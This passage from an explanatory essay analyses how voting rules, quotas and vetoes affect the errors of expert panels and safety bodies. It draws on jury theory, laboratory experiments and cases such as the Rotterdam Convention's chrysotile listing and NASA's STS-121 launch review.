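Bell-curve scores meet this condition. Under unanimity, with the scores in the earlier example, the nine members would set their cutoff below the halfway point between the two peaks. The panel would then raise false alarms in about 6% of harmless cases and miss about 9% of dangers. These rates are far lower than 13% and 37%, although the members are no more skilled at the halfway cutoff.

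Under unanimity, the errors shrink slowly as the group grows. With 99 members, there would still be about 1.3% false alarms and 3.3% missed alarms, which is slightly worse on average than nine members with a simple majority. The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds far out in its tails, where evidence is very strong. An engineer who has found a specific reason why a failure cannot occur may have such evidence, but an expert who merely finds the data unconvincing probably does not.

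### Hung juries

The unanimity rule in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model is one-sided, because a jury that fails to agree on conviction acquits. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Aquittals*, notes, however, that 49 US states require unanimity both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases. A jury that cannot agree on either verdict is hung, which leads to a mistrial.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds mistrials to the model. A juror's vote can then change the outcome in two ways, by turning a conviction into a mistrial or an acquittal into one. If nine votes are needed to trigger an intervention and nine to decide against it, a member with reassuring evidence is four times as likely to face eight votes against intervening as eight in favour. When that member's vote changes the outcome, voting to intervene would therefore usually deadlock a panel that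 was about to reach the right decision. Blocking a correct intervention also does less harm than in the model without mistrials, because another panel will hear the case.

The working-paper version, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and finds that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. For panels of nine at even odds, only about one decision in 262,000 would be wrong. But a panel would agree unanimously only 13% of the time, so reaching a decision would take between seven and eight fresh panels on average, or about 67 independent experts. A court can perhaps wait for a retrial, but a body responding to an outbreak would have to account for the harm from the disease during the delay. If a motion to intervene fails whenever the votes fall short, the body is closer to the one-sided model.

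### Talking before the vote

So far we have assumed that members don't talk before voting, which is unrealistic for a committee. Coughlan also considers a straw poll, in which members cast a secret, non-binding vote and see the totals before casting their real votes. Suppose all nine members would fire if at least five had evidence of danger. If they vote honestly in the straw poll, everyone learns how many have such evidence and then votes the same way. The panel then makes each error 2% of the time, even if it needs unanimity to fire. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a false report could only mislead people who want the same thing.

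*Deliberative Voting*, by Gerardi and Yariv, extends the argument by showing that free discussion makes a broad class of non-unanimous rules equivalent. Suppose nine members agree after discussion to vote for an intervention. One member who votes differently cannot change the outcome if the quota, the number of votes needed to trigger the intervention, is eight or lower. If they agree to vote against it, one member cannot trigger it alone if the quota is two or higher. An agreement that holds under one quota from two to eight therefore holds under the others. Under unanimity, a single member can still block an intervention that all nine agreed to trigger.

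Groups with different quotas could achieve the same results in equilibrium, but the equivalence doesn't guarantee that they will, and a group can also settle into a bad equilibrium in which nobody listens. The argument also assumes that discussion takes no time or effort and that everyone stays until it is finished. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can vote at any time or keep gathering information. In their model, stricter voting rules and more diverse preferences lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members than supermajority rules. For example, five members who want to go home can end the discussion if the quota is five, but they need two more if both decisions require seven votes.

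### Members who disagree about the stakes

Discussion is harder when members disagree about how bad a missed alarm would be. Suppose the base rate of danger is 5%, and three of the nine members think a missed alarm is 10 times as bad as a false one, three think it is 100 times as bad, and three think it is 10,000 times as bad. If they knew all the evidence, the first group would trigger the intervention when at least five members had evidence of danger, the second when at least four did, and the third when at least three did.

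If members discuss their evidence honestly, the quota determines whose cost ratio the panel follows. The panel triggers the intervention on three pieces of evidence if the quota is between one and three, on four if it is between four and six, and on five if it is seven or more.

But members may not be honest in the discussion. Under unanimity, the most worried members know that the panel needs five reports of danger to intervene. If one of them has reassuring evidence, their report changes the outcome only if exactly four others have reported danger, and in that case they would want to intervene. They therefore do better to claim evidence of danger that they don't have. At low quotas, the least worried members have the opposite incentive and may conceal real evidence of danger. More generally, Coughlan proved that if members' preferences differ and everyone knows how, no voting rule can guarantee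 that they all tell the truth.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) found in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that members may be more honest if they don't know each other's preferences. In their example, a "reluctant" juror wants to convict only if all three jurors have evidence of guilt, while a "willing" juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror is reluctant with probability q, and nobody knows the others' types.

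Under majority rule, a willing juror with evidence of innocence has to consider two cases in which lying would change the verdict. If both of the others are reluctant and have evidence of guilt, the lie brings about a conviction that the juror wants. If both are willing and have evidence of innocence, the lie convicts someone whom all three think innocent. Honesty is the better choice if the second case is at least as likely as the first, which means that

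((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / [p³ + (1 − p)³].

The reluctant juror's condition is the same with q and 1 − q swapped. If evidence is right 80% of the time, all three jurors can be honest as long as q is between about 36% and 64%. If it is right only 60% of the time, q has to be between 48% and 52%. Better evidence widens this range because jurors are more likely to have seen the same thing, so a lie more often misleads people who already agree with the liar.

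Under unanimity, a member can safely exaggerate the danger in discussion, listen to what the others report, and still vote against triggering the intervention if the others' evidence is reassuring. The lie affects the outcome only when the member wants the intervention. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under fairly general assumptions, fully honest discussion is an equilibrium under unanimity only if members could never disagree once they had shared all their evidence. They point out that this contradicts the common belief that a need for consensus makes people share more. Their results are also a reason not to ask members to declare their leanings before a discussion, because honesty depends on others not knowing those leanings.

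Other models are kinder to unanimity, or to discussion in general:

- Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, change the assumptions about evidence so that its consistency also matters. Members can then share everything honestly in many cases, even if they may still disagree afterwards.
- *A rationale for unanimity in committees* supposes that members also gain or lose personally from how they vote, perhaps because colleagues or the public will judge them. Under majority rule, each member can cast the comfortable vote and leave the right decision to others. Under unanimity this is harder, because more of the responsibility falls on each vote.

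The second model may describe many safety bodies well. Signing a public call to halt a popular product has personal drawbacks for an expert, who therefore has some reason under a majority rule to hope that five colleagues will sign instead.

### Laboratory committees

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people reason this way. Groups of three or six guessed which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, some of them after a straw poll.

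Without a straw poll, the theory predicts that under unanimity, 31% of participants whose ball suggests innocence will vote to "convict" in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six. The actual figures were about 36% and 48%. People voted against their own evidence more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted. The theory did worse at predicting group verdicts. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, as intuition suggests but contrary to the theory.

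The shortfall in the larger groups helps to explain this. If members of a group of six who have evidence of innocence vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, the share of innocent defendants the group convicts falls from 19% to under 7%. In the panel of nine, if members with reassuring evidence voted to fire 50% of the time instead of 75%, the unanimous panel would raise false alarms in only 1% of harmless cases but miss 61% of dangers. A trigger body that requires unanimity should therefore worry more about missed dangers than the equilibrium figures suggest.

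*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common or conflicting interests. When participants could not communicate, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the direction that theory predicts. Free communication greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. This fits the theory of deliberation for groups with common interests, but participants with conflicting interests also shared more information than the pessimistic models predict. Laboratory participants may dislike lying, or they may not work out when a lie would benefit them.

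Communication was free in these experiments, but Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, charged for it in some of their sessions. Each member of a group of five privately drew one ball from a box, and the group had to decide whether the box contained seven blue balls and three red ones or the reverse. A correct decision earned each member 100 points and a wrong one earned nothing. After the draw, members could pay 20 or 60 points a minute to chat. The voting rule also determined how many members had to agree before the chat could start.

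| Rule | Votes for blue | Votes for red | Members needed to start chatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Consensus | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Under consensus, each member earned one point if the group failed to agree. When chatting was free, groups under majority and consensus did about equally well, and those under the veto rule did slightly worse. When chatting cost points, groups under majority and veto chatted significantly less, while almost every group under consensus still chatted. Groups under consensus then made the best decisions, followed by those under majority and then veto.

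Consensus had an advantage partly because chats were harder to start under the other rules. One member could open the discussion under consensus, whereas one member could prevent it under the veto rule. Under simple majority, five sincere votes already produce the best decision that the five draws allow, which is right 84% of the time, so members have little reason to pay for a chat. Under consensus, five members who vote on their own draws agree only 17% of the time and nearly always need to talk. Under the veto rule, strategic voting without discussion is right about 67% of the time in equilibrium, so a chat could raise each member's expected earnings by about 17 points. Chats lasted 16 seconds on average across the experiment, which would cost 5 points at the lower price and 16 at the higher one. Groups under the veto rule therefore had the most to lose if one member didn't want to talk.

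In half of the rounds, Puca and colleagues also gave one member of each group three draws instead of one. These experts increased communication under every rule but improved decisions only under majority and consensus.

### Voting in turn

Members who vote one after another can learn from each other without discussion, but they can also copy each other's mistakes. Suppose the panel of nine votes in turn by simple majority, and danger and safety are equally likely at the outset. Each member votes for whichever seems more likely given the earlier votes and their own evidence. If their evidence exactly offsets the earlier votes, they follow their own evidence.

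If the first two members both vote to trigger the intervention, the third should do the same even with reassuring evidence, because those two votes outweigh one member's evidence. The third vote therefore reveals nothing new, and every later member is in the same position. The first two votes agree in 68% of cases, and the panel is then unanimous. Overall, the panel makes each type of error 6% of the time, three times as often as if the members had voted simultaneously. A unanimous vote cast in sequence is wrong about one time in 17, whereas one cast simultaneously would be wrong about one time in 262,000. The members' evidence is still independent in this example, so only the voting procedure makes their votes depend on one another.

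Members who want to be right individually may vote against their own evidence even if this makes the panel's decisions worse. In *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, Alpern and Chen (2021) study experts who care about their reputations and vote for the answer they think more likely. They find that simultaneous voting is more reliable when the experts are similar in ability, but that voting in turn is better when their abilities differ enough and the order is right. For three experts, the one with middling ability should vote first, the best second and the weakest last.

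The best expert should not vote last. Suppose three experts are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is right 83% of the time. If the best expert votes second, the third can see when the first two disagree and side with the better one, so the panel is right 90% of the time. If the best expert votes last, the other two may already have formed a majority, and accuracy falls back to 83%. Voting first has a different drawback when the best expert is only slightly better than the others. Both colleagues will still follow the first vote, even when their combined evidence should outweigh it.

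Courts differ on which judges vote first. Alpern and Chen cite the Sanhedrin, where the most junior judges went first, and the US Supreme Court, where the most senior do. In their earlier simulations of juries with up to thirteen members, starting with the ablest worked better than a random order or the reverse. But a body can use this finding only if it knows its members' abilities, and seniority may be a poor guide to them.

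Members of the FDA's advisory committees on new drugs used to vote in turn. In the late 2000s, the agency moved to simultaneous voting so that earlier votes would not sway later ones. Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, fitted a model of voting to the committees' records and concluded that members had herded when they voted in turn. They needed a model because a run of identical votes is weak evidence of herding. Committee members read the same trial results and hear the same presentations, so they would often agree even if they couldn't see each other's votes. Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the discussion beforehand, in which a respected member who speaks first can start a herd.

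### Whom to appoint under a given quota

The effect of appointing an unusually worried or reluctant member depends on the quota, the number of votes needed to intervene. If members share their evidence honestly, a panel with a quota of k intervenes once its k-th most easily convinced member is convinced. Under simple majority this is the middle member, so replacing the most reluctant member with an even more reluctant one changes nothing. If the vote to intervene must be unanimous, the same replacement means the panel needs stronger evidence. If one vote is enough, only the most worried member matters.

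Experts can also be biased towards their own field without favouring either decision. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) considers a proposal with several aspects, each of which only one expert can assess. An expert with a strong "specialty bias" cares mainly about the aspect they assess, while one without it cares equally about all of them. An epidemiologist, an economist and a logistics expert on a panel that can close a border might have such biases.

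In the model, experts without the bias vote more strategically, since they care about what the others have found. Suppose nine experts each receive a score that is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 (strongly against firing) to 1 (strongly in favour). The next table gives the lowest score at which an expert votes to fire.

| Votes to fire | No specialty bias | Half-strength bias | Full bias |
|---|---|---|---|
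| 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.8 | −0.29 | 0 |

Under unanimity, unbiased experts vote to fire unless their score is in the most reassuring tenth, because their vote changes the outcome only when everyone else is in favour. The panel fires in 39% of cases when its members are unbiased, 1.9% with half-strength bias, and 0.2% with full bias. A committee of specialists who each insist on being satisfied about their own field can therefore almost never agree to act, even though no member is opposed to acting.

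Name Correa and Yildirim then ask whom an official would appoint if that official, unlike the experts, also counts the cost of change and so prefers stronger evidence before acting. The answer does not move steadily in one direction as the quota rises:

- If few votes are enough, the official wants experts with the least bias, because they respond to the low quota by demanding stronger evidence.
- At intermediate quotas, unbiased experts relax their standards too much for the official, who therefore prefers the most biased specialists.
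- Close to unanimity, the official wants a moderate bias, because some relaxation is necessary for the committee to approve anything.

When a trigger body has a high quota, an appointing official who dislikes interventions can therefore make them rarer by choosing experts who look only at their own part of the problem. The official doesn't need to change the quota or choose anyone who opposes interventions.

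Members who have not studied the case also adjust their votes to the quota. In the model, they vote against the proposal when few votes are needed to pass it and for it when nearly all are, which leaves the decision to colleagues who know more. At intermediate quotas they vote each way some of the time. Their presence makes informed members vote more sincerely, and an official who cannot find experts with the right degree of bias may prefer some uninformed members under an extreme rule such as unanimity. This works only if uninformed members know they are uninformed and are willing to defer. Under unanimity, a member who skimmed the file and voted "no" to be safe would block the intervention whatever the others had found.

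## Who can block and who can stop: the design of vetoes

A member who skims the file and votes "no" can stop an intervention only if the rule gives them a veto. A rule can give vetoes to every member, to one office or to whole boards, and the veto can apply to firing or to continuing. The table compares these designs for the panel of nine, whose members again vote sincerely and independently.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
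|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, no veto | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Every member can block the intervention | 0.00005% | 87% |
| Simple majority, but the chair can block the intervention | 1.1% | 21% |
| Three boards of three must each agree by majority | 0.1% | 28% |
| Any member can stop the activity | 87% | 0.00005% |

The chair's veto lowers the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point, because the majority vote has already filtered out most false alarms, but it raises the rate of missed dangers by 19 points. At a base rate of 5%, the veto prevents 79 false alarms per 10,000 cases and blocks the intervention in 94 dangerous cases, so it is worth having only if a false alarm does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a missed danger.

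### What agreement costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree before a group acts. They weighed external costs, which a person expects to bear when others make decisions against their interests, against decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse a decision that would hurt them. Decision costs rise with the number who must agree, and fastest near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand something in return for agreeing. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so different kinds of decision call for different rules.

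In the panel of nine, agreement to intervene can quickly become harder to reach as the quota rises. When the danger is real, the members who favour intervening are on average 0.02 votes short under a quota of five, 0.4 short under a quota of seven and 1.8 short under unanimity. Under unanimity they therefore usually have to persuade one or two colleagues whose evidence points the other way.

The idea of external costs is harder to apply to a trigger body, because unanimity eliminates them only if inaction harms nobody, and a missed alarm does harm people. For example, restricting trade in a toxic material costs its exporters money, while leaving the trade alone harms workers' health. A veto over restrictions protects exporters who have a seat, but a seat doesn't give workers the same protection because they can't veto inaction.

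### Every member can block

In committees that work by consensus, a proposal usually passes if nobody speaks against it after the chair states it. The chair seldom asks each member to say "yes". The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino calls this the rule of non-opposition, and it differs from unanimity because silence need not mean agreement. A member with doubts may stay silent because the doubts are small, a colleague knows more, or objecting is awkward.

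Consensus in this sense is easier to reach than unanimity. Suppose that, on the panel of nine, members whose evidence is reassuring object only a quarter of the time. The panel then intervenes in 63% of dangerous cases and 13% of harmless ones, the same rates as when members vote strategically under unanimity. Strategic members set their doubts aside because of what the other votes imply, whereas members who stay silent out of deference to a senior colleague may be discarding good evidence.

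When reluctant members say nothing, they let the proposal through, whether it is to start an intervention or to continue a risky activity.

Some parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, are willing to object openly and repeatedly to listing a chemical. A listing only requires exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept the chemical, so it is not a ban. A committee of 31 experts recommends chemicals for listing, and the conference of the treaty's parties then decides by consensus. A single party can block a listing, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

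The committee first recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2006, and the conference agreed that year that it met the criteria, but it has still not been listed. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). At another conference they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria. At the latest conference, in May 2025, six parties opposed the listing and the conference deferred the decision to its next meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025).

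The treaty now has 167 parties. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a justified listing, at least one would object 81% of the time. Persuading one government to drop its opposition therefore may not help much, because another could still object.

Parties have blocked other chemicals besides chrysotile. The 2025 conference considered ten chemicals and listed two, both of which some parties had blocked before. One of the eight that failed was chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that countries had agreed days earlier to eliminate, with exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention. Some delegates argued that this made a second listing unnecessary, so not every blocked chemical is a missed alarm. Brazil also complained that the expert committee bases its recommendations on poor national regulatory decisions. If that is right, the veto prevents some needless listings. But Brazil's complaint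 does not explain the opposition to chrysotile, because the parties had already agreed that chrysotile met the criteria.

The power to block can also extend beyond the final vote. Opponents of listing acetochlor, a weedkiller, objected even to discussing it further in a working group. Two countries held up their region's nominations for the conference's committees, and the conference ended without electing anyone from that region to the expert committee. If members can veto procedures as well as decisions, a body may lose the discussion that, in theory, makes consensus work.

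### One office can block

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, decides whether a financial company that is not a bank could threaten the country's financial stability. If so, the Federal Reserve supervises the company. The eCFR's *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies* requires at least two thirds of the voting members then serving to agree, including the chairperson.

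When all ten voting seats are filled, the rule requires seven votes, including the Secretary's. It counts only members serving at the time, so an empty seat does not count as a vote against. With eight members serving, six votes are enough.

If all ten were as accurate as the panel of nine, the Council would miss 27% of real dangers and raise false alarms in 0.06% of harmless cases. With the same quota of seven but without the Secretary's veto, it would miss 12% and raise false alarms in 0.09%. The supermajority already removes nearly all the false alarms, so the veto can prevent few more. Accountability is a better justification for the veto, since the Secretary answers to an elected president for a decision that puts a private company under stricter rules.

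The Secretary can block the removal of a designation as well as its adoption, so the veto favors the status quo in both cases. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the Council to re-examine each designation at least once a year, but ending one, like making one, takes the votes of two thirds of the members, including the Secretary as chairperson.

The Council has not designated a company for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and the last designated companies lost that status early in the first Trump administration. This is weak evidence about the veto, because there may have been no company that qualified, or too few members may have wanted to act. The Council's policy can also discourage designations before any vote. In 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose guidance under which it would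 examine risky activities across the industry before considering individual companies, the U.S. Treasury announced.

### Several bodies must all agree

US law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Customers can therefore lose some of the money they hold above the insured limit. The systemic-risk exception allows a more generous rescue if the normal approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Using the exception requires the agreement of two thirds of the FDIC's board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the president.

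These hurdles are meant to prevent needless rescues, which cost money and encourage banks to take risks. At full strength the two boards have five and seven members, so the exception needs four votes from the first, five from the second, and the Secretary's. If all thirteen people judged independently with 80% accuracy, a needless rescue would happen once in about 160,000 harmless cases, but the system would fail to act in half of the dangerous ones. A single body of thirteen with a quota of ten, the smallest number of votes that can satisfy the actual rule, would fail to act in 25% of dangerous cases. Dividing the voters into separate bodies doubles the failures because extra votes in one body can't make up for a missing vote in another.

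Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023. By Sunday evening both boards had voted unanimously to recommend the exception, the Secretary, Janet Yellen, had approved it, and the government had announced that it would protect all depositors at that bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that Sunday. The officials' judgments were far from independent, because they were watching the same bank run and talking to each other. That makes agreement much more likely than the calculation suggests, whether or not the danger is real. One agreement is also weak evidence of how often the three bodies fail to agree, because a rescue that one of them refuses to support may leave no public record.

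George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding another can shrink the set of changes that could pass but never enlarge it. The effect depends on how much the players disagree. Suppose one board would use the exception once the probability of a wider crisis reached 10%, the other at 20% and the Secretary at 40%. If they all agree on the probability, they would use the exception only once it reached 40%. A fourth veto player who would act at 30% changes nothing, but one who would act only at 60% raises the threshold to 60%.

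Tsebelis's theory concerns what veto players want. In a trigger body, players can also misjudge the facts, so even one who wants exactly what the others want can wrongly veto an intervention. Each additional veto player who is right 80% of the time and errs independently blocks a fifth of the justified interventions that would otherwise have gone ahead. An organization that adds a sign-off because the new office "thinks the same way we do" may underestimate how many justified interventions the sign-off will block.

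### Any one member can stop the activity

A veto over continuing has the opposite problem, because it stops many harmless activities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the underlying problem, which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead because it alone expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

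In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly makes a negative value look positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If errors follow a standard normal distribution and the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four, 79% in a group of nine and 97% in a group of twenty. The group errs even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, because the most optimistic estimate decides, and that estimate becomes more extreme as the group grows. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016)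 observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders' estimates suggest the winner may have paid too much.

The unilateralist's curse applies to both kinds of veto. If any of nine members can stop an activity, and stopping it has a value of −1, somebody stops it 79% of the time. The probability is the same that somebody blocks an intervention with a value of +1 if any of the nine can block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this second case "spoiling" and cite vetoes by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, though they accept that national interests explain some of those vetoes. The same caution applies to the Rotterdam Convention. The curse describes people who want the same outcome and misjudge it, so it may not explain much about a government that is protecting its asbestos mines.

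### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act or block alone should do so less readily, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The most obvious way to resolve a disagreement is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this takes time and may not produce agreement, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

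People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without communicating. Each person asks what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group, because their decision matters only in that case. A strategic voter reasons the same way by assuming that their vote is pivotal. If true values and estimation errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the bar should be 0.54, and with four it should be 1. Extending the calculation to nine people gives a bar of about 1.45. An action with a true value of −1 then goes ahead 6% of the time, compared with 79% if all nine use a bar of zero, while an action with a value of +1 still goes ahead 97% of the time.

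This remedy works well in theory, but the nine have to know how many others could act, how reliable everyone's estimates are, and that the others are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it would waste everyone else's judgement. More plausible rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote and accept the result, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if one believes a majority would approve. With nine people and a true value of −1, a majority approves the action only 0.7% of the time. For a trigger body, this amounts to replacing individual vetoes with an ordinary quota.

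Limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out the people affected, as well as those who never acquired the ability because they thought the action unwise. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding anyone who intends to act whatever the result, since such a person would influence the others' decisions without giving up anything.

The main objection Bostrom and colleagues raise to their own argument is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession, using the historical record to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged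 dissent so strongly that they partly corrected for the curse. Likewise, if fear of seeming alarmist already keeps members of a safety body quiet, asking them to hold back further would cause missed alarms.

### The shuttle launch that two officials opposed

In June 2006, NASA held a two-day review to decide whether the space shuttle Discovery was ready for its next flight, STS-121. Three years earlier, foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and led to its destruction on the way home. Engineers rated the risk from 37 small foam ramps on the tank as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected foam from the ramps to cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights.

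When the review board's chair polled the members, all were "go" except the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. When a reporter asked how this could be explained, Griffin replied that NASA could in principle stand down unless everybody wanted to fly, but then it would not need an Administrator, according to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006).

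The poll therefore did not give every member a veto, though it appeared to. Griffin had a reason to avoid giving everyone one. If each member of a board of twenty wrongly voted "no-go" on 5% of safe flights, and their errors were independent, individual vetoes would block 64% of safe flights. But O'Connor and Scolese led the offices responsible for safety and engineering, and the official risk rating supported them, so they were not just the most pessimistic of many similar judges.

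They did not try to stop the flight either. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that both wrote by hand on the readiness certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to proceeding. By Urfalino's definition, the board had reached a consensus without being unanimous. O'Connor considered the risk too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, so he voted "no-go" to pass the decision to the top of the agency rather than to veto the flight.

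They distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing the crew. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) published, they said the ramps should be redesigned before the flight but did not threaten the crew's safe return. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. But the rescue shuttle would have had the same kind of ramps, so one design fault could have affected both shuttles. O'Connor acknowledged that launching the rescue shuttle would be a difficult decision.

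Griffin also disputed the risk rating, because these ramps had not caused the loss of any of the 114 previous flights. But that record doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Even if each flight had a 2.6% chance of such a loss, there would be about a 5% chance of 114 flights without one. At 2.6% per flight, the chance of at least one loss over the sixteen flights that Griffin mentioned would be about a third. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but this doesn't settle who was right, since a flight with a 1% chance of disaster would very probably return safely too.

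The open dissent was a change from earlier practice. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, recalled that before the Columbia accident people with doubts might have said nothing in the meeting and voiced them in the hall afterwards. If the dissenters had done that this time, the board might have appeared unanimous.

### Keeping a veto in check

A body can keep a veto and still limit the damage when someone uses it mistakenly or out of self-interest. The next table uses the same panel of nine, which decides by simple majority and has a chair who can block the intervention. In the last row, an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time decides whether the chair's veto stands when at least five other members want to intervene.

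| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The chair's veto is final | 1.1% | 21% |
| Seven of the other eight can override it | 1.1% | 11% |
| Six of the other eight can override it | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| An independent reviewer can overturn it | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Letting six of the other eight members override a veto prevents most of the missed alarms it causes and keeps nearly all of its protection against false ones. Supporters of reform have tried to add a similar override to the Rotterdam Convention. In 2017 they proposed allowing a listing with 75% of the votes, so that with all 167 parties voting, it would take 42 to block a listing instead of one. According to the campaigning magazine Hazards, the governments that were blocking the listing of chrysotile blocked this proposal too. In 2023 other parties proposed a separate list for chemicals on which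 the parties had failed to reach consensus. It would have bound only countries that ratified it, but the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. An override is much easier to include when drafting a rule than to add later, because veto holders can block the change.

When members share errors, they can override the one objector who has independent evidence. Requiring written reasons helps to distinguish that objector from one who is protecting an interest. Written reasons show whether the objector disputes the danger or only dislikes the intervention, and others can check the factual claims. O'Connor and Scolese each made this clear in two handwritten sentences. But requiring reasons doesn't stop a determined objector, and the rules often require them from those who intervene rather than from those who object. The Treasury Secretary must document a decision to use the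 systemic-risk exception, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, must review it. The law requires neither when an official refuses to use the exception, so a mistaken refusal leaves less of a record than an unnecessary intervention.

A time limit can make a veto lapse unless its holder renews it. This helps if new evidence arrives before the deadline, or if a second person must agree to the renewal. If each person is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both will wrongly maintain a veto only 4% of the time. If a stubborn holder can renew the veto alone, the time limit adds paperwork but does little else.

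The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it ends the veto or the discussion. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed that the Rotterdam conference drop any item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings. This would have ended the discussion, so objectors could have blocked an item permanently by holding out for only three meetings. Kazakhstan, which had itself opposed listing chrysotile, withdrew the proposal after a debate.

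With a time limit on vetoes over continuing, one member can order a short stop, but a longer one needs more support. For example, any member of the panel of nine could halt an activity for a week, after which the halt would continue only if five members agreed. The panel would still briefly halt 87% of harmless activities, but it would extend the halt in only 2% of them. If a week's halt does 1% as much harm as a lasting one, the brief halts together do about as much harm as raising the rate of lasting false alarms by 0.9 percentage points. The benefit is that the activity stops before the panel has had time to meet. In Toyota's car factories, any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line unless a team leader resolves the problem first, which keeps most stops short.

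Independent testing suits vetoes that depend on a disputed fact. If the Financial Stability Oversight Council cannot tell whether a US company is a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company, and must consider the results before voting on a designation. The Federal Reserve's chair sits on the Council, so the examiner is not fully independent of the voters. The Rotterdam conference could use a similar procedure for some of its disputes. Argentina argued that private certification bodies treat listed pesticides as banned, and that this shuts its farmers out of markets. Observers replied that the main certifiers had classed these pesticides as hazardous before any listing. Somebody could check this against the certifiers' lists, but when delegates asked for outside experts to answer their questions, they were told that none were available.

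Engineers can sometimes test a risk only by taking it. NASA's engineers did not understand why the ramps had not shed larger pieces of foam, and a wind tunnel test of an earlier redesign had failed. Bill Gerstenmaier, the official who polled the board, said NASA almost needed to fly the shuttle to collect more data. New onboard cameras would film the foam as it came off.

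## What happens when the votes are not reached

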